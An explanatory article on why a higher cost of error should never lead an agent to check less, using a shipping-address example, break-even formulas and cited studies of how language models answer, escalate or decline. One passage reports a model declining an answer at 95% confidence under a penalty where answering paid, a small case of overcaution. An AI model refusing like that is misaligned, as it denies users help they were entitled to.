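# Monotonicity of decisions in stakes: why higher costs of error should not lead to less checking

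## Acting, checking and declining when mistakes have a cost

Monotonicity of decisions in stakes is the principle that if the consequences of being wrong get worse and nothing else changes, an agent may have good reason to start checking a belief before acting on it, but has no reason to stop checking. The principle comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and applies to people as well as software. Researchers have recently tested whether language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) meet requirements of this kind by stating a penalty for mistakes and observing how the models respond.

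*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that holds a customer's shipping address. The customer supplied it sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and the agent's record gives it a confidence of 0.72. The agent is about to send either routine printed matter, such as leaflets, or a valuable item to that address. The address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases. Lost leaflets can be reprinted, and asking the customer to confirm the address would be more trouble than the mistake. For the valuable item, the agent should ask first. A score that depends only on facts about the address, such as its age or source, is the same for both parcels, so it cannot distinguish between them.

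### When a check pays for itself

In the simplest case, the decision depends on three quantities. The probability of error, *p*, is the agent's probability, before any check, that acting would be a mistake. In this example, it is the chance that the customer has moved. The cost of error, *L*, also called the stakes, is what the agent loses if it acts and is wrong. The cost of checking, *c*, is the time, money or effort a check takes, whatever its result.

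Suppose that the check is perfect, so that it always exposes a stale address, and that correction is free, so that sending the parcel to the right address costs nothing extra once the agent knows it. Acting unchecked then costs nothing if the address is good and *L* if it is stale, which makes an expected cost of *pL*. Checking costs *c* either way, and nothing more. (The value of a successful delivery is the same on both routes, so it drops out.) An agent that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore check when

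$$pL > c$$

and act unchecked when *pL* is smaller than *c*. The two options are equally good when *L* equals *c/p*, the break-even cost of error.

If *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 10 euros, perhaps the price of a phone call and somebody's time, the break-even cost of error is 10/0.05, or 200 euros. The results for four parcels with different costs of error are as follows.

| Cost of error (*L*) | Expected cost of acting unchecked (*pL*) | Cost of checking (*c*) | Better choice |
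|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | 2.50 | 10 | act |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | act |
| 400 | 20 | 10 | check |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | check |

Skipping a worthwhile check can waste more money than making a needless one. Checking the 50-euro parcel wastes 7.50 euros on average, and a needless check can never waste more than it costs. Sending the 1,000-euro parcel unchecked wastes 40 euros on average, and that amount grows with *L*.

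The break-even point also depends heavily on *p*. An agent that took the recorded confidence of 0.72 at face value would put *p* at 0.28. The break-even cost of error would then fall to about 36 euros, and the agent should check all four parcels. Wang and colleagues do not take such figures at face value, because models' reported confidence tends to be too high. They estimate the chance of error from features such as the age and source of the stored entry. It is therefore hard to fault a single decision without knowing the agent's estimate of *p*. An agent that checks at 100 euros may be wasting money, or it may put the chance that the address is wrong above 5%.

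A check is worth making only if its result could change what happens next. If the warehouse will send the parcel to the stored address whatever the customer says on the phone, the call costs 10 euros and saves nothing, however much doubt it removes. Wang and colleagues base their method on this point, which they take from older work on the value of information.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same inequality for a slightly different choice. A language model makes a prediction, then either implements it or escalates the decision to a human. Escalating costs a fixed amount of the human's labour, a wrong implementation costs more than that, and a right one costs nothing. They prove that, if the model estimates its own accuracy correctly, it minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its probability of being right is below a single threshold, which is 1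 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%. The shipping figures fit the same formula. An agent that is 95% sure of the address should act at *L* = 100, where the threshold is 90%, but not at *L* = 400, where it is 97.5%. The inequalities match because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the truth, which makes escalation a perfect check with free correction.

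They also consider an estimate that is off by a constant amount. A model that overrates its accuracy by 10 percentage points behaves as if the threshold were 65% instead of 75%. It will implement too often and do worse as a result, but a single threshold still separates its choices.

### Reversals

The four parcels form a matched set, which is one question or task posed at several levels of stakes with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A reversal is a pair of cases in a matched set where the agent checks when the stakes are lower but acts without checking when they are higher.

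An agent is expected to switch from acting to checking as *L* rises, as happens between 100 and 400 euros in the table above. Switching from checking to acting as *L* rises is a reversal, which violates monotonicity. For example, an agent might phone the customer about the 100-euro parcel but send the 400-euro parcel without calling. An unusual opinion of the address can't justify this, because no single value of *p* makes both choices best.

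An agent can avoid reversals and still make poor decisions. An agent that never checks has a flat policy, meaning it makes the same choice at every cost of error, so it cannot reverse. With the figures above, it would still lose an average of 10 euros more than it should on each 400-euro parcel and 40 euros more on each 1,000-euro parcel.

### Declining, and the scoring rule in tests of language models

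Whether or not a check is available, an agent may be able to decline, which means refusing to act or answer at a fixed cost or reward. Checking and declining both avoid the mistake, but only checking still gets the parcel delivered. In the address case, Wang and colleagues would have the agent decline to ship the valuable item if it could not get the address confirmed. If the check itself can be wrong, declining outright can be better than checking first when the cost of error is high enough.

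Most tests of language models let the model decline, usually by answering "I don't know", but don't let it check. A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and minus λ for a wrong answer, and the prompt states the value of λ, which corresponds to *L*. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test called RiskEval, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) both use this rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests a λ of 1 for help with homework and 100 for medical diagnosis.

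The best policy follows in two lines. Write *q* for the probability that the answer would be correct, so that *q* = 1 − *p*. Answering has an expected score of

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-\lambda) = q(1+\lambda) - \lambda ,$$

and declining scores 0. Answering therefore pays when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

Mohamadi and colleagues put penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 in their prompts, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, about 83%, about 96% and about 99%. A model that is 95% sure of an answer should give it at the two lower penalties and decline at the two higher ones. Its break-even penalty is 0.95/0.05, or 19. This has the same form as *c/p*, the loss from taking the safe option divided by the probability of error. Declining loses the 0.95 of a point that answering would earn on average if mistakes carried no penalty.

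The calculation is easy, but models don't always do it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) includes two sampled outputs for a question where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and the stated confidence was 0.95. In one, the model calculates 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and concludes that it should answer. In the other, it mentions the size of the penalty and concludes, without calculating, that the potential loss outweighs the potential gain. With a penalty of 8, the threshold for answering is about 89% confidence, so declining at 95% gives up an expected 0.55 points.

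Wu and his co-authors also vary the reward for a correct answer. As long as declining scores 0, only the ratio of penalty to reward matters. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so it breaks even when a correct answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1. If a correct answer earns 4 or 8 points instead, even a model with no idea of the answer should guess.

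### Stating the threshold outright

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, instead of giving only a penalty and leaving the model to work out the threshold. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) into λ/(1 + λ) gives back *t*, so the stated threshold matches the penalty. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess never does worse than declining. Some human exams have used similar scoring. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT took marks off for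 wrong answers, or gave partial credit for blanks, and many candidates knew how sure they had to be before a guess was worth making.

Other tests use the same rule on a different scale. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, so the expected score of answering is *q* − *t*. In Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), declining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns nothing.

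| Scoring rule | Correct | Declining | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 1 − *t* | 0 | −*t* |
| Moon | 1 | *t* | 0 |

Multiplying the first row by 1 − *t* gives the second, and adding *t* to the second gives the third. Neither step changes which choice is best, so in all three rows answering is better than declining exactly when *q* exceeds *t*. But the rows would look different to someone reading the prompt. In Moon's version, a higher *t* raises the score for declining and leaves the score for a wrong answer unchanged, so the stakes rise only in the sense that someone who answers wrongly forfeits more.

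Reversals can also occur with declining, when an agent declines at a lower cost of error but answers at a higher one. Moon states the requirement in terms of the threshold *t*: if a model's beliefs do not shift with *t*, it cannot decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one while following the rule. This is useful to an experimenter, who can see what the model does but not the probability it assigns to being right.

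Thresholds of this kind are much older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits C. K. Chow's 1970 paper with both the cost-based model and its optimal strategy. Chow, who had earlier worked on machines that recognise printed characters, asked when a machine that sorts inputs into classes should "reject" an input, meaning make no decision about it. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state his answer, which is that the machine should reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. If rejecting costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should choose a class only when that class's probability is above 80%. In the notation used here, it should reject when *pL* exceeds the cost of rejection, which is the shipping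 rule with a different safe option.

Chow's rule requires only a rough estimate of probability, except near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine with an 80% threshold only has to determine whether its probability of being correct is above 80%, since it should make the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

These rules all give one best choice for each situation, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a model normally draws each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability. Even when the model always takes the most likely token, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that processing a prompt in a batch with others changes the rounding in the arithmetic,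 which can swap two nearly tied tokens. A model's decision policy, the mapping from situations to choices seen in its behaviour, therefore often gives a probability of checking or declining at each cost of error.

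## Why a higher cost of error cannot justify less checking

An agent phones the customer about a 100-euro parcel, then ships a 1,000-euro parcel without phoning. Three arguments show that the agent has made a mistake somewhere in this reversal. The first uses the expected costs in the break-even rule, and the last needs no probabilities.

### Two inequalities that cannot both hold

Write *L*₁ for the lower cost of error and *L*₂ for the higher one. An agent that minimises expected cost checks at *L*₁ only if *c* is at most *pL*₁. It acts unchecked at *L*₂ only if *pL*₂ is at most *c*. An agent that does both therefore needs

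$$pL_2 \le c \le pL_1 .$$

If *p* is above 0, dividing by it gives *L*₂ ≤ *L*₁, which contradicts the assumption that *L*₂ is the higher cost. If the agent is exactly indifferent between checking and not checking at *L*₁, checking is strictly better at *L*₂.

The proof has five premises:

- The agent minimises expected cost.
- The probability of error is the same in both cases, and above 0.
- The cost of checking is the same in both cases.
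- The check is perfect and correction is free.
- Acting unchecked and checking are the only options.

Calling about the 100-euro parcel implies that *c/p* is at most 100, and shipping the 1,000-euro parcel without a call implies that *c/p* is at least 1,000. No number satisfies both, so an observer can tell that the two decisions are inconsistent without knowing *p* or *c*.

Expected-cost minimisation rules out reversals within a matched set and, conversely, any choices without a reversal are consistent with it. For example, if an agent acts at 50 and 100 euros and checks at 400 and 1,000, any break-even value between 100 and 400 makes all four choices correct. Both *p* = 0.05 with *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.5 with *c* = 100 give a break-even value of 200 euros. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends theorems with this two-way structure for evaluating language models. If a model's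 choices satisfy the condition in such a theorem, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in the theorem's sense.

### Swapping the two choices

Adding up the costs of the two decisions also shows the mistake. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 10, the totals are as follows.

| | 100-euro parcel | 1,000-euro parcel | Total expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversal: check the cheaper parcel only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
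| Swapped: check the dearer parcel only | 5 | 10 | 15 |

In general, the swap saves

$$(c + pL_2) - (pL_1 + c) = p(L_2 - L_1).$$

The swap saves 45 euros whatever a call costs, because both rows contain exactly one check. If a call cost 1 euro, the totals would be 51 and 6 euros. If it cost 100 euros, they would be 150 and 105.

The swapped pair isn't always the best one. The agent should check both parcels at 1 euro a call and neither at 100 euros a call. But the reversal always wastes at least 45 euros, because the agent could have saved that much without making more calls.

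This argument covers a case that the inequalities do not, in which the clerk has time for only one call. Acting unchecked at *L*₂ then no longer implies that a call would cost more than it saved, since the clerk may have run out of time. The swap still applies because it uses only one call. Its premises are that the clerk wants to minimize total expected cost, that *p* is the same for both parcels and above 0, and that a call about either parcel costs the same and works equally well.

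### An argument without probabilities

Both arguments so far assume that the agent cares only about average cost. Many people don't, and would pay much more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. The principle holds for them too, provided the check is perfect.

Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 does not change the result of checking, which is still a sure loss of *c*. It makes acting without checking worse if the address is stale and no better if the address is good.

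1. By checking at 100, the agent treats a sure loss of 10 as at least as good as acting with 100 at risk.
2. Acting with 100 at risk is better than acting with 1,000 at risk, because it is never worse and sometimes better. (This is dominance.)
3. So a sure loss of 10 is better than acting with 1,000 at risk. (This is transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.)

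An agent that acts unchecked at stakes of 1,000 has gone against its own preferences. The argument requires dominance, transitivity, a perfect check, some possibility of error, and preferences that stay the same between the two cases. The agent doesn't need a numerical estimate of *p*, and the argument holds even if the agent enjoys gambling or considers only the worst possible outcome.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on whether language models meet these premises. It analyses how several models choose between investment portfolios. Their choices rarely formed cycles and respected mean-risk dominance, which means favouring a higher average return for the same risk and a lower risk for the same return. That is enough for the proof, since raising *L* lowers the average result of acting and increases its variance. However, the models were less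 steady when economically irrelevant features of the question changed, which threatens the premise of constant preferences. Andrews also cites work by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the standard axioms of expected utility, with fewer in models that reasoned at greater length. The proof uses one of those axioms, transitivity, but not the more contested axiom of independence, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which is preferred.

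### Checks that miss some errors

A phone call may not settle the matter. The customer may confirm the old address out of habit. Suppose that a check catches a share *d* of errors and never raises a false alarm. An agent that checks then pays *c* and still loses *L* with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the advantage of checking over acting unchecked is

$$pL - \big[c + p(1-d)L\big] = pdL - c .$$

If a check catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the expected benefit of checking still rises with *L*, and the break-even cost of error becomes *c*/(*pd*). With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 10 and a check that catches 80% of errors, the break-even cost rises from 200 to 250 euros. The inequality proof and the swap argument both still hold with *pd* in place of *p*. Swapping the reversed pair now saves 36 euros instead of 45.

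False alarms change little. If the check wrongly holds back some good parcels, the expected cost of those delays does not depend on *L*, so we can include it in *c*.

The same product of loss and probability appears in more elaborate models. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, considers an agent that works from a simplified record of its past and can pay once to find out whether the record is good enough for the task. When a good and a bad record are equally likely beforehand, the most it should pay is

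$$Tr \cdot \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{2} .$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds ahead and *r* is the loss per round from relying on a bad record, so *Tr* corresponds to *L*. TV measures how well free evidence separates the two possibilities, from 0 (useless) to 1 (decisive). The fraction is the chance of guessing wrong from that evidence alone, which corresponds to *p*. Doubling the number of rounds doubles how much a check is worth.

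Checks can also come in several strengths. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of language-model agents that pass work to one another. Moving to the next stronger check is worthwhile when

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \lambda\,(1-g)\,\mu \times \text{extra share of errors caught},$$

where λ is the loss from a corrupted output, μ is the chance that the incoming work is already corrupt, and *g* is the chance that the agent's own step fails. A check on incoming work can't repair a failure in the agent's own step, so even a perfect check is worth little when *g* is large. A higher λ can only favour stronger checks.

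If every agent in the chain uses the same level of checking, μ depends on that level and the formula no longer applies. The paper then compares the long-run total cost of each level, which is the cost of checking plus λ times the long-run error rate. A higher λ therefore still favours the level that lets fewer errors through.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that can also decline. With one check that is wrong equally often in both directions, the best choice moves from acting unchecked to checking to declining as the cost of error rises, though it may skip checking if the cost of checking is high. The agent may therefore stop checking at very high stakes, but it then declines rather than going back to acting unchecked.

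### The exception for some risk-averse agents

The dominance argument does not extend to imperfect checks. When a check misses an error, the agent loses both *L* and *c*. Raising *L* therefore makes both checking and not checking worse, and for a risk-averse agent it could in principle make checking worse by a larger amount.

To see when, let *u* be the agent's utility from a gain or loss of money, and *u′* its marginal utility, the value to the agent of one more euro. The expected utility of checking minus that of acting unchecked is

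$$\big[1-p(1-d)\big]u(-c) + p(1-d)\,u(-L-c) - (1-p)\,u(0) - p\,u(-L).$$

Differentiating with respect to *L* gives *p*[*u′*(−*L*) − (1 − *d*)*u′*(−*L* − *c*)]. The advantage of checking therefore never shrinks as *L* rises, provided that

$$u'(-L) \;\ge\; (1-d)\,u'(-L-c) .$$

The left side is the value of an extra euro to an agent that has lost *L*. The right side is its value to an agent that has lost *L* and also paid for a check that failed, multiplied by the share of errors that checks miss. A perfect check makes the right side zero. For a risk-neutral agent, an extra euro is always worth the same, so the condition reduces to 1 ≥ 1 − *d*. The condition can fail only for an agent to whom the last few euros matter far more than the few before them.

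Strong risk aversion alone isn't enough for a reversal. The usual measure is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −*u″*/*u′*, which Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, use to rank agents by risk aversion. For one standard family of utility functions, the coefficient has the same value α at every level of wealth, and the condition becomes

$$1 \ge (1-d)\,e^{\alpha c} ,$$

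which does not involve *L*. If the inequality holds, the advantage of checking rises at every *L*. If it fails, the advantage never rises. Since paying for a check is pointless when there is nothing to lose, the advantage starts below zero and stays there, and the agent never checks at all. It cannot reverse in either case. A reversal requires risk aversion that grows as the loss grows.

One hypothetical agent of this kind has 1,000 euros and values an extra euro in proportion to 1 over the cube of its wealth. Let *p* = 0.05, *c* = 10 and *d* = 0.8 as before. This agent acts without checking when 100 euros are at risk, checks at 975, and acts without checking again at 985. Losing 985 euros would leave it with 15, or with 5 if it had first paid for a check that missed the error. An extra euro is worth 27 times as much to it when it has 5 euros as when it has 15, so it accepts a 5% chance of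 ending with 15 to avoid a 1% chance of ending with 5.

A milder form of risk aversion almost removes the exception. If the value of an extra euro is inversely proportional to wealth (logarithmic utility), a larger loss leads the same agent to check less only when that loss and the price of the check would together leave it less than a millionth of a euro. The exception disappears if the check draws on something that does not add to the loss, such as a separate budget of time.

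Some language models become more cautious as sums grow. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), where "stakes" means the amount of money involved, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's value to avoid risk at the smallest amounts and about 15% at 10 million dollars. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The increase doesn't show that the larger models meet the condition for a reversal, because an agent with a constant Arrow–Pratt coefficient would also give up a larger percentage on a larger gamble but never reverses.

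### Single crossing

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice to move in only one direction as circumstances change. The central part of this condition is the single-crossing property. With checking ordered above acting unchecked, the property holds if checking that is at least as good at some *L* is also at least as good at every higher *L*, and checking that is strictly better at some *L* is also strictly better at every higher *L*. On a graph of *pdL* − *c* against *L*, the line crosses zero once, from below.

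Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, also define a strict version, in which "at least as good" at the lower value becomes "better" at the higher one. Every best choice at *L*₂ is then at least as high in the order as every best choice at *L*₁, so how an agent breaks ties can't cause a reversal. Checking satisfies the strict version whenever *p* and *d* are above 0.

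Shannon and Milgrom's theorem also requires that the parts of a decision reinforce one another, or at least not work against one another. A single choice between checking and acting has only one part, so it meets this requirement automatically. The requirement matters if the agent can also insure the parcel. Suppose that insurance costs a flat 30 euros and the check catches 80% of errors. The agent should phone about a 400-euro parcel, for an expected cost of 14 euros. It should insure a 10,000-euro parcel instead of phoning, since phoning alone has an expected cost of 110 euros. Amir and Rietzke show that a weaker requirement is enough for comparing just two situations, namely that there is one problem "between" them whose parts reinforce one another.

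Averaging can also break the single crossing property. An agent may average over several values of *p* when unsure of it, or a researcher may pool the choices of many agents. Quah and Strulovici point out in *Aggregating the single crossing property* that two functions can each have the property while their sum does not. This problem does not arise for agents that minimise expected cost, because *pdL* − *c* rises with *L* for every *p* and *d* above 0, so any average of such lines rises too.

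### When nobody can see the check

An observer may see people's choices and mistakes but not the effort behind them. For example, someone who glances at a contract and someone who reads it twice may both sign it. For such situations, Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of which patterns of mistakes could come from someone who sensibly weighs the cost of information against its benefits.

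The test has two conditions. No Improving Action Switches requires each action to be the best one given the information that the person's choices reveal. No Improving Attention Cycles requires that moving the person's attention among several problems not increase the total value of the choices, before subtracting the cost of attention. This generalizes the swap argument. Rearranging the same attention leaves its total cost unchanged, so any increase in value would come at no extra cost.

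In the simplest case, a person picks one of two actions and earns a reward *x* for picking the right one. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the person's accuracy at rewards *x*₁ and *x*₂. Exchanging them must not help, so

$$x_1a_1 + x_2a_2 \ge x_1a_2 + x_2a_1, \quad\text{or}\quad (x_2-x_1)(a_2-a_1)\ge 0 .$$

Accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. A wrong answer forfeits the reward, so raising the reward raises the cost of error by the same amount.

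Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran this experiment with students in New York. Each screen showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and the student had to choose the action that paid off for that number. Students could neither decline nor buy a separate check, but they had no time limit and could count the balls. A correct choice earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards the chance of winning 40 dollars, and each student faced each reward level 50 times. Paying in chances of a prize removes the effect of risk aversion, because expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning.

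Most of the students (81%) showed no significant violation of either condition. Dean and Neligh call the test undemanding. Someone whose accuracy never changed would pass the attention condition, just as a flat policy contains no reversals. In another experiment, they varied the prior probability of each number of red balls. The attention condition then imposed no restriction, because the model allows the cost of information to change with those probabilities. Comparing checks at different values of *p* has a similar weakness.

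*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the attention condition is a special case of the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to test whether a shopper's purchases could come from one consistent set of preferences. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) restates both of Caplin and Dean's conditions as tests for agents built on language models.

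### Agents that choose at random

A language model may check on some runs and not on others at the same cost of error, and the swap argument also applies to its rates of checking. If the rate falls from *r*₁ to *r*₂ as the cost of error rises from *L*₁ to *L*₂, exchanging the two rates saves *p*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*L*₂ − *L*₁) on each pair of decisions when the check is perfect. If *p* is 0.05, an agent that checks 80% of the time at 100 euros and 30% of the time at 1,000 euros wastes at least 22.50 euros per pair.

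Whether a sensible but noisy agent checks more often as *L* rises depends on the source of the noise. Suppose its estimate of *p* varies from run to run, independently of *L*, and it makes the best choice given each estimate. It then checks on every run where its break-even cost is below *L*. Raising *L* can only add runs to that group, so the checking rate can't fall. Individual runs can still look like a reversal if the agent happens to be doubtful on a run at 100 euros and confident on one at 1,000.

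The noise may instead enter the comparison between the options, so that the agent usually picks the better one but makes more mistakes when the two are close. Single crossing is then not enough. Keffert and Schweizer explain why with an example about risk aversion. Two gambles have the same average and the same worst outcome, but one has more spread among its good outcomes. Every risk-averse agent prefers the gamble with less spread. But an extremely risk-averse agent cares about little except the worst outcome, so it is nearly indifferent and noise often determines its choice. A moderately risk-averse agent picks the safer gamble more reliably. Choice rates rise only if the strength of the preference rises too.

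For an agent that minimises expected cost, the strength of the preference for checking is *pdL* − *c*, which rises with the cost of error *L*. For the risk-averse agents above, the strength of this preference does not always rise. With logarithmic utility, 1,000 euros and the 80% check, the advantage of checking peaks when the loss would leave the agent with 12.50 euros, and shrinks for larger losses. A noisy agent with these preferences would check less often beyond that peak, although checking would remain its better option until the loss was close to the largest it could bear.

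The noise also must not grow faster than the advantage of checking. The rate of checking still rises with *L* if the size of the noise is proportional to *L*. But if it is proportional to the square of *L*, the rate peaks when *L* is twice the break-even cost, then falls towards one half.

The agent may also misread the stakes. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, studies agents that see only a noisy signal of their situation. He assumes single-crossing preferences, and signals that tend to be higher when the true value is higher. Choice frequencies fit these assumptions exactly when higher options become relatively more common at higher values. With two options and two costs of error, this means the agent must check at least as often at the higher cost. Bhatt stresses that this tests both assumptions together. A lower rate of checking at the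 higher cost could come from the agent's preferences, or from signals that make a large loss look like a small one.

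## When less checking at higher stakes is rational

A dispatcher who phones about a 100-euro parcel and then ships a 1,000-euro parcel without phoning may have a good reason. The more expensive parcel might hold a medicine that would spoil while she waits for an answer, or a colleague might have confirmed its address that morning. The proof against reversals assumes that the two parcels don't differ in ways like these. It also assumes that she can only ship or check, but she may also be able to decline.

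### Adding the option to decline

Suppose the customer can only say whether the stored address sounds right, and can't supply a new one. If the customer says no, the agent can cancel the order, at a fixed cost. It can also cancel without phoning. Wang and colleagues work out the best policy for this kind of choice. They assume the check has the same probability of being right, called its reliability, whether the address is good or stale.

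Suppose the probability of error is 0.2, the check's reliability is 0.9, declining costs 10 euros and checking costs 1 euro. The probability that an address is good and the check confirms it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that it is stale and the check wrongly confirms it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The check therefore confirms 74% of addresses, of which 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, are stale. Among the addresses it rejects, 0.18/0.26, or 69%, are stale.

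An agent that checks, ships after a confirmation and cancels after a rejection has an expected cost of

$$1 + 0.02L + 0.26 \times 10 = 3.6 + 0.02L .$$

Acting unchecked costs 0.2*L* on average, and declining costs 10 euros. Acting unchecked is therefore cheapest when *L* is below 20 euros, checking is cheapest between 20 and 320, and declining is cheapest above 320.

| Cost of error (*L*) | Act unchecked | Check, then take the better option | Decline | Best choice |
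|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | act |
| 100 | 20 | 5.60 | 10 | check |
| 300 | 60 | 9.60 | 10 | check |
| 400 | 80 | 11 | 10 | decline |

Wang and colleagues prove that the choices come in this order for any probability of error strictly between 0 and 1 and any reliability above one half. They say the demand for checks can rise and then collapse.

### Information that cannot change the decision

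Checking stops at both ends of the range because the answer would no longer change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues credit the principle behind this to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on the value of information.

At *L* = 10, shipping unchecked has an expected loss of 2 euros. If the agent phones and the customer confirms the address, the expected loss from shipping falls to 0.27 euros. If the customer rejects it, the expected loss rises to 6.92 euros, which is still less than the 10 euros that cancelling would cost, so the agent ships anyway. The two losses, weighted by the probability of each answer, average 2 euros, the same as without the call. Phoning therefore costs the agent 1 euro without changing its decision or reducing its expected loss from shipping.

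If an agent will take the same action whatever a check shows, a favorable result lowers the expected loss from that action and an unfavorable one raises it, but the average stays the same. A program that scored each check by how much it reduced the expected loss of a fixed action would therefore never rate a check as worth running.

At *L* = 400, the agent would cancel if it could not check. A confirmation from the customer would still leave a 2.7% chance of losing 400 euros, an expected loss of 10.81 euros, so the agent should cancel whatever the customer answers.

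The check saves the most, 6.40 euros before subtracting its price, at *L* = 50 euros, where an agent without it would be indifferent between shipping and cancelling. Its value shrinks on either side, reaching zero when *L* is about 14 euros and when *L* is 370 euros. If a call cost more than 6.40 euros, the agent should never phone, and should ship when *L* is below 50 euros and cancel when it is above.

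The upper limit exists because the check makes mistakes. A perfect check would remove all the risk, however large *L* was. If it cost 1 euro, the agent should ship unchecked when *L* is below 15 euros and check whenever *L* is higher. At high stakes, a perfect check is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 8 euros, which is the 10-euro cost of cancelling multiplied by the 80% chance that the address is good and cancelling is unnecessary.

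The limit also depends on how many checks the agent can buy. Suppose it can consult a second source, equally reliable and independent of the first. If both confirm the address, the probability that it is stale is 0.3%. The agent pays for the second check only if the first confirms, and ships only if both do. At *L* = 400, this strategy has an expected cost of 6.04 euros, against 10 for cancelling, and checking remains worthwhile until *L* reaches 2,380. But a single check is worth nothing at *L* = 400, so an agent that valued checks one at a time would not buy the first.

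Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with their own software, a gate that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. They added a fallback that looks two checks ahead whenever no single check seems worthwhile. In one configuration, the fallback raised the share of safe actions allowed from 17% to 100% and average spending on checks from 0.059 to 1.213 units.

Economists have studied more generally how an extra option affects the value of information. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, uses the example of a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained or broken. At first, the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any evidence helps. The doctor then gets a third option, gentle exercises, which are worse than doing nothing for a sprain but better than doing nothing for a break. The exercises are the best treatment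 when the doctor is unsure, so evidence that shifts the odds only slightly no longer changes the treatment and has no value.

Surgery has a different effect. It is the best choice only when the doctor is confident that the bone is broken and displaced, so it takes over cases from the cast and leaves the choice between a cast and nothing as it was. Whitmeyer calls an option of this kind "refining" and proves that a single added option never lowers the value of any information, whatever the agent believed beforehand, exactly when it is refining. (He sets aside options that are never uniquely best.)

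Declining usually resembles the exercises, because it is most attractive when the agent is in doubt. Suppose that a parcel belongs at one of two equally likely addresses and that delivering it to the wrong one costs 100 euros. A hint that makes one address 60% likely reduces the expected loss from 50 euros to 40. If the agent can hold the parcel back for 10 euros, it should do so with or without the hint, so the hint is worth nothing. Having this option makes the agent better off but gives it less reason to investigate.

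### Why acting unchecked does not return

A short argument shows that an agent that minimises expected cost never goes back to acting unchecked as *L* rises, however many checks it can buy and whether or not it can decline. Any plan, such as "phone, then ship if the customer confirms", has an expected cost of the form

$$a + bL ,$$

where *a* covers the checks and any cancellations, and *b* is the probability that the plan ends in a wrong delivery. For acting unchecked, *a* is 0 and *b* is *p*. No plan can have a larger *b*, because the agent can send the parcel to a stale address only if the address was stale to begin with.

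Raising *L* by 100 euros therefore adds 100*p* to the cost of acting without checking and at most 100*p* to the cost of any other plan. Any plan that was better than acting without checking before the increase is still better afterwards.

In an experiment that offers all three options, a model that checks at 300 and declines at 400 may be following the best policy. If *p*, *a* and *b* are the same in both versions, a model that checks or declines at 300 and acts unchecked at 400 cannot be following the best policy. An experimenter who records only whether the model checked could not tell a switch from checking to declining from a switch from checking to acting unchecked, because checking falls in both.

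### Changing only the cost of error

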